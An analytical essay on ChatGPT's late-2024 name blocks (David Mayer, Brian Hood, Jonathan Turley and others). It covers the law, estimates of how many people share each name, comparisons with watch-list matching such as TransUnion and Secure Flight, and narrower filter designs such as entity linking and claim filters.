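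Masnick thinks that users should be responsible for what they do with a chatbot's output, so anyone who publishes a false story without checking it should be liable. On this view, OpenAI blocked names to appease people who should have directed their complaints elsewhere. His argument fits the Walters case well, because the journalist doubted what ChatGPT told him. It doesn't help Holmen much, because he was afraid that someone would read the story and believe it, and a neighbour could do that without publishing anything.

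Masnick also doubted that requesting deletion from a language model makes sense, since it is not a database. He is right about how the models work, but the CNIL considers that large language models generally contain personal data that people can extract. It therefore applies the same rights to them and takes the technical difficulty into account when deciding what a company must do.

OpenAI explained the blocks by saying that withholding information can protect people's privacy. This makes most sense for someone like Holmen, who has no public role and whom most users have no need to ask about. It is less convincing for Turley, a well-known commentator who wanted ChatGPT to stop making an invented accusation against him.

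OpenAI also has a form for people who want ChatGPT to stop using their personal data. In it, the company promises to balance privacy against "public interests like access to information" and does not guarantee removal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*. The policy is sensible, but a name block is a poor way to carry it out. An employee can weigh these interests before adding a name, but the filter then blocks questions about Turley's court testimony as well as questions about a false accusation.

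### Whether the law required such a wide block

None of the laws, rulings or guidance discussed here required OpenAI to suppress a name for everyone who has it. The GDPR gives people rights over data about themselves. When several people share a name, the CNIL advises companies to ask for extra details so that they can find the right person's data. However, it gives this advice about training data and does not repeat it for lists of blocked names.

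In a draft of the same guide, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), the CNIL considered a model that writes fiction and happens to give a character a real person's name. It said that whether such a text counts as personal data must be decided case by case. The CNIL has since replaced that draft, but the example suggests that a matching name alone does not show whom a text is about.

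Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also closed a complaint against OpenAI without any reported name block. The complaint came from the person who had asked for a copy of their training data. OpenAI offered to filter their verified personal data out of future training, and the commission treated the matter as resolved when the person did not reply. This is limited evidence, because the complaint was not about a false statement and the person had earlier said they were dissatisfied.

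The law gave OpenAI a reason to block too much rather than too little. If a narrow filter missed one version of the bribery story, Hood could sue. Another Brian Hood who got an error message had no false statement to sue over and no obvious way to make OpenAI change its list.

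## How many people share a name, and what earlier name lists did to them

The United States alone probably has about 180 people called Brian Hood. No official table gives the number, so anyone who wants to know how many people a name block covers has to estimate it. The census files count first and last names separately and, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), include no combinations of the two.

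### Estimating the bearers of a name

The usual method multiplies the number of people with the surname by the share of the population with the first name:

estimated bearers = people with the surname × (people with the first name ÷ everyone counted)

In 2020, 37,738 people in the United States had the surname Mayer, according to Name Census' *Mayer*, a web page that republishes the official figures. That is 12.63 in every 100,000, which implies that the surname file covers about 299 million people. Name Almanac's *David* (2026) gives the census count for the first name as 2,813,017, or about 0.94 percent of 299 million. If Mayers are called David as often as everyone else, there are about 355 David Mayers.

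The same calculation works for the other names. Name Almanac's *Brian* (2026) reports 1,011,020 people called Brian in 2020, and another Name Almanac (2026) page reports 717,208 called Jonathan. For the surname Hood, world-names.info lists 52,395 people. Its rate implies the same total of 299 million, so the count presumably comes from the same census. The figures for Faber and Turley are older. For 2010, Name Census' *Faber last name popularity, history, and meaning* gives 10,039 Fabers, and 23andMe's *Explore the Family Name Turley* gives 10,524 Turleys.

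| Name | People with the surname | Share with the first name | Estimated US bearers |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Mayer | 37,738 (2020) | 0.94% | 355 |
| Brian Hood | 52,395 (2020) | 0.34% | 177 |
| David Faber | 10,039 (2010) | 0.94% | 94 |
| Jonathan Turley | 10,524 (2010) | 0.24% | 25 |
| Jonathan Zittrain | 100 (assumed) | 0.24% | 0.24 |

Using surname counts from 2010 makes little difference. The number of Mayers fell by 4.6 percent between 2010 and 2020, and the number of Hoods fell by about 5 percent from the 55,174 reported in 23andMe's *Explore the Family Name Hood*. If Faber and Turley declined at a similar rate, the estimates are too high by about five people for Faber and about one for Turley.

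The number of Zittrains has to be assumed because the surname is so unusual. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) lists only names with at least 100 bearers. If there are 100 Zittrains, the formula predicts 0.25 Jonathans. Since one certainly exists, the more useful figure is the chance that at least one of the other 99 shares his first name, which is about 21 percent on the same assumptions. If there were 1,000 Zittrains, the formula would predict two or three Jonathans. Either way, a block on this name affects very few people besides the law professor.

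A website that estimates how many people have any given name uses the same multiplication with different inputs. *How Many People Are Named David Morgan?* (2026) uses birth records and death rates to put the share of Davids at 0.831 percent, and applies it to a current population of about 343 million. The result is 2,633 David Morgans. For David Mayer, this method gives about 360, which is close to the census-based figure partly by luck, because the website's lower share of Davids and larger population roughly cancel out.

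### Why the estimates are rough

The formula wrongly assumes that a person's surname gives no information about their first name. Surnames cluster by race and Hispanic origin, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). In 2020, 91 percent of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic. Parents from different backgrounds also tend to choose different first names, so some combinations are more common than the formula predicts and others are rarer.

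How common a first name is also depends on region and age. Since 1910, parents in Massachusetts have named babies Brian 1.4 times as often as national figures would predict, and parents in Texas only 0.6 times as often, according to Name Almanac. The name peaked in 1972, when 36,477 babies received it, and only 979 did in 2025. A surname concentrated in Massachusetts, or among people now in their fifties, would therefore have more Brians than the formula predicts.

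About 90 percent of Mayers described themselves as White. In the extreme case where every David in the country belonged to one group, and that group made up 60 percent of the population but 90 percent of Mayers, the estimate would rise by half, from 355 to about 530. Davids are actually spread across many groups, so this kind of clustering should change the estimate by less. There are probably a few hundred David Mayers, but the exact figure of 355 isn't reliable.

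The smaller estimates are also sensitive to chance. Even if first names and surnames were fully independent, an estimate of 25 Jonathan Turleys would be consistent with a true number from about 15 to 35.

All of these figures cover only the United States. The estimate of 177 therefore leaves out Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whose complaint apparently led to the block. The theatre historian David Mayer also lived outside the country, in Manchester, and an American count would be of little use for Guido Scorza, who is Italian. Most of these names must be shared by more people worldwide, but no single register covers every country.

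The number of people with a name also differs from the number a string match would catch. Someone registered as David Mayer may appear in most documents as Dave. A letter-for-letter filter would miss the American politician David R. Mayer whenever the text included his middle initial. But it would catch David Mayer de Rothschild, whose surname is not Mayer, whenever his full name appeared, as well as people who died long before the 2020 census.

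### The precision of a name block

The number of namesakes does not show how often a block stops the wrong text. That depends on which of them people mention. The standard measure is precision:

precision = blocked mentions of the protected person ÷ all blocked mentions

The remaining blocked mentions are false positives. OpenAI has not published how often its filter stopped a reply or who those replies were about, so the precision of the real blocks is unknown. The following invented numbers show how precision could vary for a well-known law professor.

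| Where the name appears (invented numbers) | Blocked mentions | Mentions of the professor | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a public figure | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |
| Class lists, letters and family records | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Both together | 1,200 | 971 | 81% |

When people ask a chatbot about someone they don't know, they usually ask about a person they have read about or seen on television, so nearly all such questions will concern the famous person with that name. A name in a class list or family tree will hardly ever refer to the famous person, because these documents simply list whoever is in the class or was born into the family.

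The combined figure of 81 percent doesn't show this difference. It could also change even if the list of blocked names stayed the same. Suppose people started using the chatbot mainly to work on documents, so that it blocked 100 mentions in questions and 2,000 in documents, while its precision in each stayed the same. Then only 107 of the 2,100 blocked mentions, or about 5 percent, would be about the professor.

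A simple model connects precision with the estimates of bearers. Let *f* be the share of mentions that people make because the protected person is famous, and assume that all of these are about that person. Let the other mentions fall equally on all *n* people with the name, including the famous one. Then:

precision = *f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *n*

If half of mentions are due to fame, precision is 52 percent for a name with 25 bearers and 51 percent for one with 94, so the number of namesakes makes almost no difference. If none are, precision is 4 percent with 25 bearers and about 1 percent with 94. A name block is fairly precise, then, for someone who is very famous or has a very rare name, and both are true of Zittrain. It works worst for a private person with a common name, such as a David Morgan who has been falsely accused of a crime.

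Even high precision has limited value, because every blocked reply about the right Turley counts as a success, even if the reply was true. The share of blocked replies that would have repeated the false accusation is smaller, perhaps much smaller. High precision also does little for another Jonathan Turley, because every blocked reply about him is a false positive, whether the overall precision is 97 percent or 5 percent.

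### The historian and the militant's alias

Governments and companies checked people's names against lists long before chatbots existed, and false matches could be serious. The historian David Mayer spent his last years dealing with one, because Akhmed Chatayev, a Chechen militant on a terrorist watch list, had used "David Mayer" as an alias. Mayer's family told The New York Times that the coincidence had thwarted his travel plans, frozen his financial transactions and blocked important academic correspondence.

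Mayer was born in 1928 and Chatayev in 1980, so even a rough comparison of their ages would have told them apart. Chatayev died in 2017, but Mayer's difficulties continued until his death in 2023, at 94. The alias made the problem worse by extending the listing to a second group of namesakes. People called Akhmed Chatayev are probably rare outside the Caucasus, but several hundred people in the United States alone are called David Mayer.

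This account comes from his family. The newspaper did not name the banks, airlines or agencies involved, so it is unclear whether each of them matched on the name alone or ignored other information it had. Mayer's daughter Catherine said he would almost have enjoyed the trouble with ChatGPT, because it would have vindicated the effort he had put into his own case.

### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

The best-documented example of matching on names alone comes from an American court case. TransUnion, a credit bureau, collects records of people's debts and payments and sells reports on them to lenders. It also offered lenders a service called Name Screen, which checked whether a customer might be on a list kept by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury. American businesses generally may not deal with the people on this list, who include terrorists, drug traffickers and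 other serious criminals.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), when a lender asked for a report, TransUnion ran its ordinary credit check and used another company's software to compare the customer's name with the OFAC list. If the first and last names matched those of someone on the list, TransUnion added an alert to the report calling the customer a "potential match". It compared no other information, and the law firm Nixon Peabody (2021) points out that this left out birth dates, Social Security numbers and even middle initials. Credit files normally contain this kind of information, so TransUnion could probably have used it to rule out many of the matches.

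Sergio Ramirez found out about the alert in 2011, when he tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealership told him he could not buy on credit because his name was on the government's "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as* (2021). The newspaper said his name was similar but not identical to one on the list, which seems to conflict with the Court's account of an exact match. Both could be right if the listed man had other names that the software ignored.

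Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their credit files. They argued that TransUnion had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act by failing to use reasonable procedures to keep the files accurate. The evidence showed that TransUnion had passed the alert to a third party for only 1,853 of them, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021). For the other 6,332, it showed only an alert in TransUnion's own records. The Supreme Court ruled that people need an actual injury, not just a potential one, to seek damages in federal court, and it set aside the judgment the whole class had won.

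The class had 8,185 members, but TransUnion may have flagged other people too. That number alone is not enough to calculate what share of Name Screen's alerts were correct. The Court did conclude that Name Screen had generated many false positives, and that thousands of law-abiding Americans shared a first and last name with someone on the list.

TransUnion's alert used the words "potential match," which were literally true, and TransUnion did not block anyone from getting a loan. The dealership still treated the alert as a reason to refuse credit. Labeling possible matches can do serious harm if the people who read the label have no easy way to check it, or no reason to risk ignoring it.

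### Birth dates and Secure Flight

American air travel is an example of a government adding more information to a name. Airlines used to compare passengers with the government's watch lists themselves. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) developed Secure Flight to take over that job, according to *Aviation Security* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The TSA started using Secure Flight in 2009 and had moved all domestic and foreign airlines to it by November 2010, according to a later GAO report.

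Federal News Network reported that Secure Flight checks a passenger's name, date of birth and gender before the airline issues a boarding pass. Airlines had to start collecting the extra details, a change that Nextgov's *TSA improves program to check airline passengers against terrorist list* (2009) linked to more accurate matching and fewer false positives.

Matching on birth date as well as name removes nearly all accidental matches, provided that both records contain the correct date and the system requires an exact match. Sixty years contain about 22,000 dates. If the birth dates of 355 David Mayers were spread evenly over them, each man would share his full birth date with about 0.016 of the others on average. For 2,633 David Morgans, the figure would still be only about 0.12.

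Gender does almost nothing to help tell apart people who share the names in the ChatGPT case. Name Almanac reports that only 2,554 of the 2.8 million Davids in the 2020 census were women or girls. Gender is more useful for names such as Harley or Quinn, which the U.S. Census Bureau found to be split almost evenly between the sexes.

The matching is less exact than this arithmetic suggests. A watch list may contain a false name or an uncertain birth date, so a system that accepted only perfect matches could miss people who are on the list. GAO noted that Secure Flight could still misidentify passengers whose names and birth dates were similar to those of someone on a list.

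Passengers who keep being misidentified can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme. If officials agree that there has been a mistake, they add the person to a cleared list. GAO reported that people on this list then pass the check nearly 100 percent of the time. But passengers first have to realise why they are being stopped and then prove who they are.

Little evidence shows how much Secure Flight reduced misidentification. Officials predicted that 99 percent of passengers would be able to print their boarding passes at home once they had given the required details. That figure covered all passengers, most of whom had never resembled anyone on a watch list, and officials gave no comparable figure for the old system. In 2009 GAO recommended that the TSA periodically check its false positives and false negatives, and the TSA agreed. Five years later, GAO's report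 *Secure Flight* found that the TSA still lacked timely and reliable information on all known matching errors.

There appears to be no published figure comparing misidentification before and after the change. Misidentification very likely fell, because two people rarely share both a name and a birth date, but the size of the fall is unknown.

### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

Passengers give airlines their birth dates in order to travel, but a chatbot usually isn't given the birth dates of the people its users mention. Someone who asks for help with a letter to Brian Hood is unlikely to mention his birth date and may not know it. OpenAI could have stored each protected person's birth date, but the filter would rarely have had another date to compare it with. Asking users for one would also mean collecting personal data about people outside the conversation. A filter would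 have to rely on other clues, such as a job or home town, which are less exact and harder for software to compare.

A cleared list would not work well for ChatGPT either. It works for air travel because the same person presents the same identity for every flight. If OpenAI agreed that a teacher called Brian Hood was not the Australian mayor, it could perhaps lift the block on the teacher's own account. But his colleagues and relatives would still get an error when they wrote about him, because the filter would still match his name.

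The harms also differ. Name Screen wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists to businesses that were deciding whether to deal with them. The historian's false match disrupted his travel plans and froze financial transactions. ChatGPT's error message contained no accusation, and users lost only a reply. For most people, one failed chat is far less serious than a refused loan, so the TransUnion case shows how easily name matching goes wrong but not how much harm comes to people who share a name blocked by ChatGPT.

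If Secure Flight misses a match, a dangerous person may board a plane, so the TSA has a reason to accept many false positives. If a chatbot's filter misses a name, the chatbot may repeat a false story about one person. That can do real damage, as Hood and Turley feared, but it is a weaker reason to block replies about hundreds of other people with the same name.

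## What the block did to namesakes, other users and the people it protected

Nobody with a blocked name appears to have published an account of trying to use ChatGPT, apart from the people the blocks were presumably meant to protect. No one appears to have measured how many replies the blocks stopped, or who those replies were about. The AI Incident Database's *David Mayer*, an entry in a public register of AI failures, is based on three press reports and lists "David Mayer" as a single party harmed by a single incident, although several hundred people have that name.

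Reporters or the people concerned observed some of these effects. Others were demonstrated in tests set up to produce them, and the rest are inferred from how the filter worked.

### Namesakes who used ChatGPT

If a David Mayer had asked ChatGPT to improve his CV in late November 2024, the reply would probably have failed at the first line, where the applicant's full name normally goes. A cover letter might have failed at the signature, after ChatGPT had written everything else. Both examples are inferred from tests in which almost every kind of text containing the name produced the error.

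People often use ChatGPT for this kind of work. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of how ChatGPT responds to users with different names, lists writing a CV among 66 common tasks. According to the study, ChatGPT can store a user's name from one chat and use it in later ones, for example to fill in a form.

The closest thing to a namesake's experience is a test of ChatGPT's personalisation settings. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reported that a user had changed their name to David Mayer in those settings and asked ChatGPT to recite the account information, but this also failed. Tangermann, in *ChatGPT Crashes If You Mention the Name “David Mayer”*, mentions a user who did the same thing, quite possibly the same person. The test shows that the filter stopped the name even when a user had entered it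 as their own, but it does not show what happened to anyone really called David Mayer.

Some users told ChatGPT that their name was David Mayer and still got no reply, according to NDTV. One prompt drew a notice that it might violate OpenAI's usage policy. A real David Mayer who saw that notice could reasonably have wondered what he had done wrong.

Most everyday chats would still have worked for him. ChatGPT could call him David, because only the first name and surname together set off the filter. Users' names also seem to come up rarely. Eloundou and colleagues describe the prompts that were unsuitable for their study, because they named the user or revealed the user's gender or race, as a "minuscule fraction". This probably understates how often names come up, since they looked only at the first message of each chat and removed personal information before analysing the text. They also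 found that replies sometimes repeated a stored name.

Ars Technica predicted that people with a blocked name would have "a much tougher time using ChatGPT". That prediction seems too strong for ordinary use but about right for job applications, forms and formal letters, which most people write less often and care about more.

How much the block inconvenienced a namesake also depended on whether they knew what caused the error. Someone who knew could leave out the surname and add it afterwards in a few seconds. But the error message did not mention the name, so before the publicity a namesake would have had to find the cause by trial and error. For people called Brian Hood, the period before the publicity lasted well over a year.

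The lack of first-hand accounts is weak evidence that namesakes had no trouble. Cuthbertson put ChatGPT's users at 250 million, about 3 percent of the world's population. At that rate, about 11 of the estimated 355 David Mayers in the United States would have used it. Americans probably used it more than the world average, but even at five times that rate, only about 55 David Mayers would have used it, and some of them would never have typed their full name. A few could easily have seen the error, given up and told nobody.

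### Teachers, employers and relatives

The block could affect namesakes who didn't use ChatGPT themselves. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. The filter would have stopped the reply at his name, so the teacher would not have received a sorted list of the whole class.

The class list is an invented example, so this effect is inferred, but the same failure occurred in a simpler task. *ChatGPT "David Mayer" Glitch* (Hamilton, 2024), an entry on the website Know Your Meme, reproduces a chat in which a user asked ChatGPT to greet a person by name. ChatGPT wrote a friendly hello to "John Doe" but produced the error when the same instruction named "David Mayer". Neither greeting required ChatGPT to state any fact about anyone.

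An employer writing a reference for someone named Brian Hood, or a daughter writing a birthday speech for him, would presumably have had the same problem, and he might never have heard about it. Eloundou and colleagues point out that when someone uses a chatbot to write a reference letter, the chat also affects the person being recommended. If an error made the employer delay the letter or write a worse one, the namesake would be harmed too. This is also an inference, and the harm was probably small, because an employer can write a letter without ChatGPT.

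A blocked name could also interrupt a user's session if it appeared in an image or web page from someone else. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, demonstrated this with images, and Ars Technica inferred that it would also work with web pages.

### Other public figures with the same name

Several people share the name David Mayer. After OpenAI removed the block, ChatGPT answered "Who is David Mayer?" by listing David Mayer de Rothschild, the American politician David R. Mayer and the late theatre historian David Mayer, according to Mashable (2024). During the block, users got an error instead. Reporters observed the error, but we can only infer that ChatGPT would otherwise have listed these three men.

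The block affected some namesakes more than others. Users could still ask about "David de Rothschild", and the politician's middle initial may have let his name through. The historian normally went by the exact name that was blocked, so a student asking about nineteenth-century theatre could have lost an entire answer because one sentence cited him.

Cuthbertson found that the major search engines and ChatGPT's main competitors did not restrict the name, so people could still read about the historian there.

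ChatGPT's answers could still be incomplete after the block was removed, because information about a person can be missing for reasons unrelated to a filter. When The New York Times asked it to identify Mayer further, it described him only as an academic and professor. It had no information about his trouble with the watch list, and it could not explain why when the reporters pointed it to articles on the subject.

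### What Zittrain and Turley lost

Jonathan Zittrain co-founded and directs the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on the internet. The centre published a screenshot of ChatGPT failing to answer "Who is Jonathan Zittrain?" (Berkman Klein Center, 2024). Zittrain also wrote in The Atlantic that ChatGPT had left him out of an answer about the centre's founders.

Zittrain observed both failures, but the filter better explains the cut-off replies than the missing name, because it ended replies rather than skipping names. If ChatGPT gave a seemingly complete list of founders without him, the model may have left him out independently of the filter. Such an omission is arguably worse for a reader than an error message, because nothing indicates that a name is missing.

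Jonathan Turley objected that OpenAI had blocked his name instead of removing the mistake. He told The New York Times that it was "rather chilling" for academics to be falsely named and then "effectively erased" after someone pointed out the error. In his column, he described the choice as being falsely seen as a felon or not being seen at all.

Several people noticed that ChatGPT failed on Turley's name, but there is no evidence of how this harmed him. He did not mention losing a reader or missing an invitation, and he acknowledged that he was still visible on other systems. He also did not believe that OpenAI was retaliating against him.

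His column raises a more general problem. People who depend on being found, especially authors, commentators and political candidates, have a reason not to report a false statement if they expect to disappear from ChatGPT as a result. This is an inference, since nobody is known to have kept quiet for that reason.

Turley asked whether people should have a "right to be known" as well as a right to be forgotten. He noted that American law has no established precedent for one, and he thought legislation would probably be needed, because companies have little reason to restore a name when no one can hold them liable for removing it. A general right would be hard to define, since a language model has no information about most people. A narrower rule that required a company to ask people before removing their names in response to its own mistake could fit his complaint better.

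The block probably also benefited Turley. In 2023 he called the false accusation "incredibly harmful", the ABA Journal reported. The accusation came to light after Eugene Volokh, a law professor in Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT for a list of law professors who had sexually harassed someone. Volokh had not mentioned Turley, so Turley could not have predicted which question would produce it. A filter on ChatGPT's replies would have stopped that answer when it reached his name.

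This protection may have been incomplete even within ChatGPT. Sportskeeda's *We have found the puppetmaster* quotes an X user who said that ChatGPT's voice mode would talk about David Mayer while the text version would not. If that is right, and the same was true of the other names, voice mode could still have repeated the accusation against Turley.

A reader of Turley's column defended OpenAI by asking whether he would agree to hold the company harmless if ChatGPT accidentally defamed him again. The question is reasonable for Turley, who could decide that being visible was worth the risk, but OpenAI does not appear to have offered him that choice. Zittrain had never asked for a block. Another Jonathan Turley, who had no dispute with OpenAI, could not have made the decision for either of them.

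### The theories about David Mayer de Rothschild

The block harmed David Mayer de Rothschild in a different way, by prompting speculation about him, although he had asked OpenAI for nothing. The Reddit question that started the speculation drew more than 550 comments within a week, according to Hamilton. One popular comment suggested that ChatGPT would be controlled to protect people with the "ways and means" to arrange it. 404 Media counted five threads about the name on Reddit's conspiracy forum and noted that the Rothschild family is the subject of many antisemitic conspiracy theories.

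Some of the posts drew directly on that tradition. Sportskeeda quotes one X user who wrote "We have found the puppetmaster" and another who thought the family might have obtained court injunctions to stop ChatGPT from discussing them. De Rothschild told The Guardian that he had never had any contact with ChatGPT.

People did speculate, but it is less certain how much of the speculation the block caused, because people had been inventing stories about the Rothschilds for a very long time. Still, the error gave them something to speculate about, since it had no obvious explanation and OpenAI did not offer one for several days.

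ChatGPT's own explanations made things worse. When users disguised the spelling and asked why it could not write the name, it answered that the name closely matched "a sensitive or flagged entity". Sportskeeda presented this as a definite answer. Another user said voice mode had blamed a safety filter, a conspiracy theory, misinformation and antisemitism. Someone who already suspected a powerful family could easily have taken either reply as confirmation, though neither was evidence of the cause.

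The theory spread even though anyone could have tested it by asking ChatGPT about "David de Rothschild". A block meant to hide him would hardly have left out that name, since many people know him by it.

The block on Turley's name raised political suspicion. One reader of his column found that Google's chatbot Gemini could discuss him and concluded that OpenAI was deliberately trying to damage his name. MRC Free Speech America also saw the error as censorship and urged its readers to contact their representatives. Gemini's answer showed that the cause was specific to ChatGPT, but not what OpenAI's motive was.

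A more informative error message might have prevented some of this, but probably not all. If ChatGPT had said it was withholding the name for privacy reasons, some users would have accepted that and others would have decided that de Rothschild had asked it to.

### Whether a block can protect namesakes too

The block arguably also helped some of the people who shared a name. Suppose an employer asks ChatGPT about an applicant called Brian Hood. If ChatGPT replies that Brian Hood went to prison for bribery, the employer may reject the applicant, even though that false story is about a different Brian Hood, in Australia. Blocking the name keeps ChatGPT from telling the story, which also protects anyone a reader might mistake for him.

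A narrower safeguard might not help this applicant. If software suppressed the story only when a question was clearly about the Australian mayor, the employer, who asked using only a name, might still see it. The theatre historian's trouble with the watch list shows that a shared name alone can transfer suspicion from one person to another.

The difference in harm also favors the block. Suppose that one false accusation hurts a namesake as much as 1,000 lost replies. If *p* is the share of blocked replies that would have contained an accusation a reader might attach to a namesake, the block leaves namesakes better off when:

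1,000 × *p* > 1 − *p*

This is true whenever *p* is greater than about one in 1,000. On these assumptions, the block could stop hundreds of harmless replies for every accusation and still be worthwhile.

The known false stories included details that would have made readers less likely to think they were about a namesake. ChatGPT placed Turley at Georgetown Law, and its false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen gave his real home town. A careful reader could use such details to rule out most other people with the name, but an employer with 50 applications to read might not be careful. Nobody has documented a case of either kind, so the idea that the block protected namesakes is an inference.

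More seriously, the calculation lumps together very different tasks. Suppose the filter stops 1,000 replies that contain the name Brian Hood. In 100 of them, someone has asked who he is, and two of those replies would have led a reader to believe the bribery story about a namesake. The other 900 are CVs, letters and class lists that would not have mentioned bribery.

| What the filter stops (invented numbers) | Accusations prevented | Harm avoided, in lost replies | Harmless replies lost |
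|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 replies | 2 | 2,000 | 998 |
| Only the 100 answers about who he is | 2 | 2,000 | 98 |

The argument correctly claims that blocking all 1,000 replies is better than blocking none, but blocking only the 100 answers would prevent the same two accusations without losing the other 900 replies. The true number of false accusations in those 900 may not be exactly zero, since a chatbot could occasionally invent a crime while improving a CV, but it should be far lower than for direct questions about who someone is.

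The argument therefore supports blocking some descriptions of a person, but gives almost no reason to block a greeting, a class list or a user's own account details. Reuben Binns, a computing professor at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs a way to make shared names unique. ChatGPT wouldn't need that for these tasks, because it can alphabetize a class list that includes a Brian Hood without knowing which Brian Hood he is.

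The argument is even weaker for David Mayer. Nobody has identified a false story that ChatGPT told about anyone with that name, so there is no known accusation that the block could have protected other David Mayers from.

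## Filters that identify the person or the claim

When a user asks "Who is Brian Hood?", a filter needs more information than the name to block the false bribery story without blocking answers about other people with that name. It can use details about the former mayor or the accusation.

### Adding context words to a name

The simplest way to improve a name block is to require certain other words near the name. The filter for Brian Hood could act only when "mayor", "Hepburn", "whistleblower" or "banknote" appears within 50 words of "Brian Hood". A birthday greeting or an electrician's CV containing his name would then pass.

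Some words are better evidence than others. Many texts mention a mayor, but few mention Hepburn Shire, so a company could give "Hepburn" three points and "mayor" one, and block any reply that scored at least three. The rule is still easy to inspect, because an employee can see which words caused a match.

The rule would block some harmless text and miss some false accusations. If a resident of Hepburn Shire named Brian Hood asked ChatGPT to draft a letter to the council about a broken streetlight, the filter would block the letter because it contains his name and the town. Someone else could ask whether Brian Hood has a criminal record, and ChatGPT could reply only that he went to prison for bribery. The filter would allow that reply because it contains none of the listed words, even though it is the one most likely to harm Hood or a namesake.

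The rule can also fail when the chatbot invents details. If it had required the name of Jonathan Turley's real employer, George Washington University, it would have missed the accusation that placed him at Georgetown Law. Requiring "law professor" instead would probably have caught it. An entry therefore works better if it lists several alternative details, including wrong ones the chatbot has already generated.

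The filter may also have to wait for context, because a reply might name Hood in one sentence and mention Hepburn in the next. The company would then have to hold back a few sentences or delete text users had already seen.

### Linking a name to one person

Entity linking means deciding from context which person a name refers to. The software compares the passage containing the name with a short description of each candidate, scores each match, and picks the candidate with the highest score, or nobody if all the scores are low. A person filter built on this method would act only when the passage matched the protected person.

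Newer systems usually use a language model to compare the passage with the description. The model turns each into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and measures how close the two lists are. A passage about "a local government leader in Victoria" can therefore match "mayor of Hepburn Shire" even though the two phrases share no words, a match that a list of context words would miss.

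The software can rule out a person with more confidence if the candidates include known namesakes. For example, a passage about David Mayer and nineteenth-century theatre is a poor match for David Mayer de Rothschild, but a description of the historian would make the distinction clearer. Wikipedia describes well-known people, but not Arve Hjalmar Holmen's neighbours or most people called Brian Hood, so the software would have to classify them as "someone else".

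The first step, finding the name, can fail. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, put the names of 939 estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers into a simple sentence and ran name-finding software on it. The software never found 14.3 percent of them. It did worst on Dutch names, missing 33.5 percent, including all 67 that contained a lower-case particle such as "van". It also could not match names that began with an accented capital, so it counted none of the 19 chatbot replies that named one car seller in the Baltic states.

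These were faults in one researcher's software, and a company with a short list could store every spelling of each name. General name detectors have had uneven results too. *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) tested three programs for masking personal data. Google's missed 51.2 percent of first names associated with Asian and Pacific Islander people and 18.6 percent of those associated with White people, even though the names were about equally common. All three programs did better on full names. The study is four years old, so its figures don't describe current software, but they do indicate what to test.

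A harder problem arises when the chatbot has already confused two people. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Volokh, 2025), a podcast on AI and law, the law professor Eugene Volokh described a lawsuit against Microsoft by Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert. Microsoft's software had correctly described Battle's job but added that he had received an 18-year prison sentence. The man who had received that sentence was a different Jeffery Battle, who had levied war on the United States. According to Volokh, each man had his own Wikipedia entry, and the software had apparently merged them.

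A person filter could easily miss this error. It might link the first sentence to the aerospace expert and the second to the convicted man, then pass both because each is true of the person it is linked to. The error is in presenting them as the same person. To catch it, the filter would have to detect that one name referred to two people within a single reply.

Entity linking can also catch replies that a name block would miss, such as one about "the former Hepburn mayor who went to prison over banknotes," which identifies Hood without his name. Media scholar Celia Lam told The Wall Street Journal that AI tools can piece together data about a person from scattered sources, so removing a name does not ensure privacy.

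### Blocking a claim after notice

A claim filter looks for a particular accusation together with a name. Volokh proposed one, which he called "notice-and-blocking", in his 2023 paper *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. His example was a man he called R.R. ChatGPT had invented a federal prosecution of R.R., along with quotations about him that it attributed to publications that had never printed them.

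Under this proposal, R.R. tells the company what is false and how to check it. An employee searches for the quotations and the prosecution and finds neither. The company then adds the accusation to a table. Without changing the model, software compares its output with the table and removes the accusation before users see it.

In 2025, Frazier and Volokh discussed a simple filter that finds the names in a reply, looks them up in a list of known falsehoods, and withholds the reply if the accusation appears in the same sentence or paragraph as the name. Volokh regarded refusing to answer questions about a name as something like a "1.0 version" of such a control. He wanted a more tailored one, but preferred even the crude version to repeating a statement the company knew was false.

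A simple filter that blocks any sentence containing both Hood's name and the word "bribery" would block the true statement "Brian Hood reported a bribery scheme" but allow the false statement "Hood paid foreign officials to win printing contracts". Volokh expected errors of both kinds and said the software might need to be more sophisticated than a word search.

A second language model could compare meanings instead, by checking whether the reply asserts the listed claim. This should distinguish a reply saying that Hood reported the bribes from one saying that he paid them. The model could still be wrong about hints, such as a sentence saying that Hood "paid a heavy price" after the scandal, or about news articles that repeat the accusation to say it is false.

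The company also has to decide how broadly to describe the claim. An entry that covers only a 2018 trip to Alaska would miss a new version of the story about Turley that is set in Peru. An entry that covers any link between Turley and sexual harassment would catch it, but could also stop ChatGPT from summarising his commentary on harassment cases.

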